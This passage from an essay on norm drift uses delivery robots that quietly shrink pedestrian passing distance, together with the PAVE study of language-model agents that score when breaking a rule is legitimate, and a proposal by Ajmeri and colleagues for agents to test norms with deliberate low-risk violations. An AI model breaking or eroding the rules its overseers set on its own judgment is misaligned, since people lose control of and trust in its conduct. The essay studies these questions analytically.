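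An advocate can be open about a step while hiding where it leads. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban. He wrote that the only real justification for banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" in preparation for confiscation. Krauthammer stated this aim openly, but a voter who had heard only that the ban would reduce crime would have judged it without knowing that aim.

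A change is safer if people can reverse it. Either council could order robots back to 100 cm with a software update, although reversing the change would get harder once cafés had put tables in the space. But in the first town, nobody knows there is anything to reverse. A council that suspected the distance had shifted could restore 100 cm in half its streets for a few months. If residents of both halves then chose 80 cm, they would probably be expressing a real preference. If residents preferred whichever distance their own streets currently had, habit would be the better explanation.

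Who gains also matters. Delivery companies save time in both towns, so their gain doesn't prove erosion, but in the second town pedestrians gain too. Volokh suggested asking whether the people who evaluate a change are impartial, and whether their measurements miss some of its harms. A company that measures delivery times but not how often people step aside will consider closer passing a success in any town.

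The answers can conflict. If pedestrians in the first town learned the history, tried both distances and chose 80 cm, the council would have good reason to keep it, even though the robots had no right to impose it. The second town's vote may not settle the matter for a blind resident who needs more room. Ajmeri and colleagues raise a similar problem, using the example of a lung patient whose coworkers don't wear masks, and they want any measure of agreement within a group to take minorities into account.

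### Breaking a rule without changing it

An agent sometimes has good reason to break a norm that should stay as it is. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) designed language-model agents for such cases and tested them in a simulated town with traffic lights. Before breaking a rule, an agent scores how legitimate the violation would be, considering whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would work as well. If the score is below the agent's threshold, it must comply, however much it would gain by breaking the rule.

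In one scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the escape route crosses a red light. Agents using GPT-4o broke the traffic rules at 81% of the relevant moments, and obeyed them again soon after escaping. Agents with an older design broke them at only 12%. Their software scored events mainly by social significance, so a fire scored little higher than everyday activity, and some of these agents waited at the red light during the fire.

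The next table shows the other main results for GPT-4o, including a version without the legitimacy threshold.

| Behaviour | Full design | Without the threshold | Older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied a jaywalker when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The jaywalking result matters most for drift. Being 15 minutes late didn't count as necessity, and neither should the 0.2 seconds a delivery robot saves by passing 2 cm closer. Copying rose sharply without the threshold, which is good evidence that the threshold had held it down.

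But the prompts told the agents which criteria to use and when to comply, so the results partly measure how well models follow instructions. The experiment also couldn't produce a drifting norm, because Yehia and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and each agent saw only what its neighbours were doing at that moment, with no record of their past conduct. They acknowledge that they didn't test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. Thirty human evaluators found the new agents' decisions more plausible than the older agents', but that doesn't establish that the decisions were right.

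The agents' obedience to officers also has a drawback. They usually held back from the fire route when an officer told them to, even when their own scores justified crossing. Deferring is sensible if the officer knows more than they do, but an equally deferential agent at the Greensboro lunch counter would probably have left as soon as a police officer told it to.

### Keeping norms and values in balance

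Ajmeri and colleagues propose a way to revise norms. They describe a system of people and AI agents as in equilibrium when its norms match its members' values. One violation may be noise, but repeated violations and open challenges suggest that a norm no longer matches those values. The organisation would then work out what had gone wrong, consider possible revisions and choose among them through a fair process that the people affected can understand. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well this would work.

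They also suggest that agents could deliberately test a norm with low-risk violations that serve some value, and explain why. A 2 cm push would probably qualify as low-risk, so the suggestion comes close to inviting boundary-pushing. The explanation distinguishes a test from boundary-pushing, as long as it reaches somebody who can decide whether to change the norm. Designers would also have to keep these test passes out of the reference pool until that person decides, or other robots would learn from them first.

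The authors worry about norms that lag behind the world, which lose people's trust, and norms that change too fast, which leave people unable to coordinate. They want to predict two tipping points, one where changing values force a norm to change and one where a norm lastingly changes people's values.

The second tipping point is a problem for using equilibrium as a goal. If years of close passes made pedestrians comfortable with 50 cm, their values and the norm would match again. A measure of the mismatch would give this town the same perfect score as a town whose residents had known about 100 cm and chosen 50 cm.
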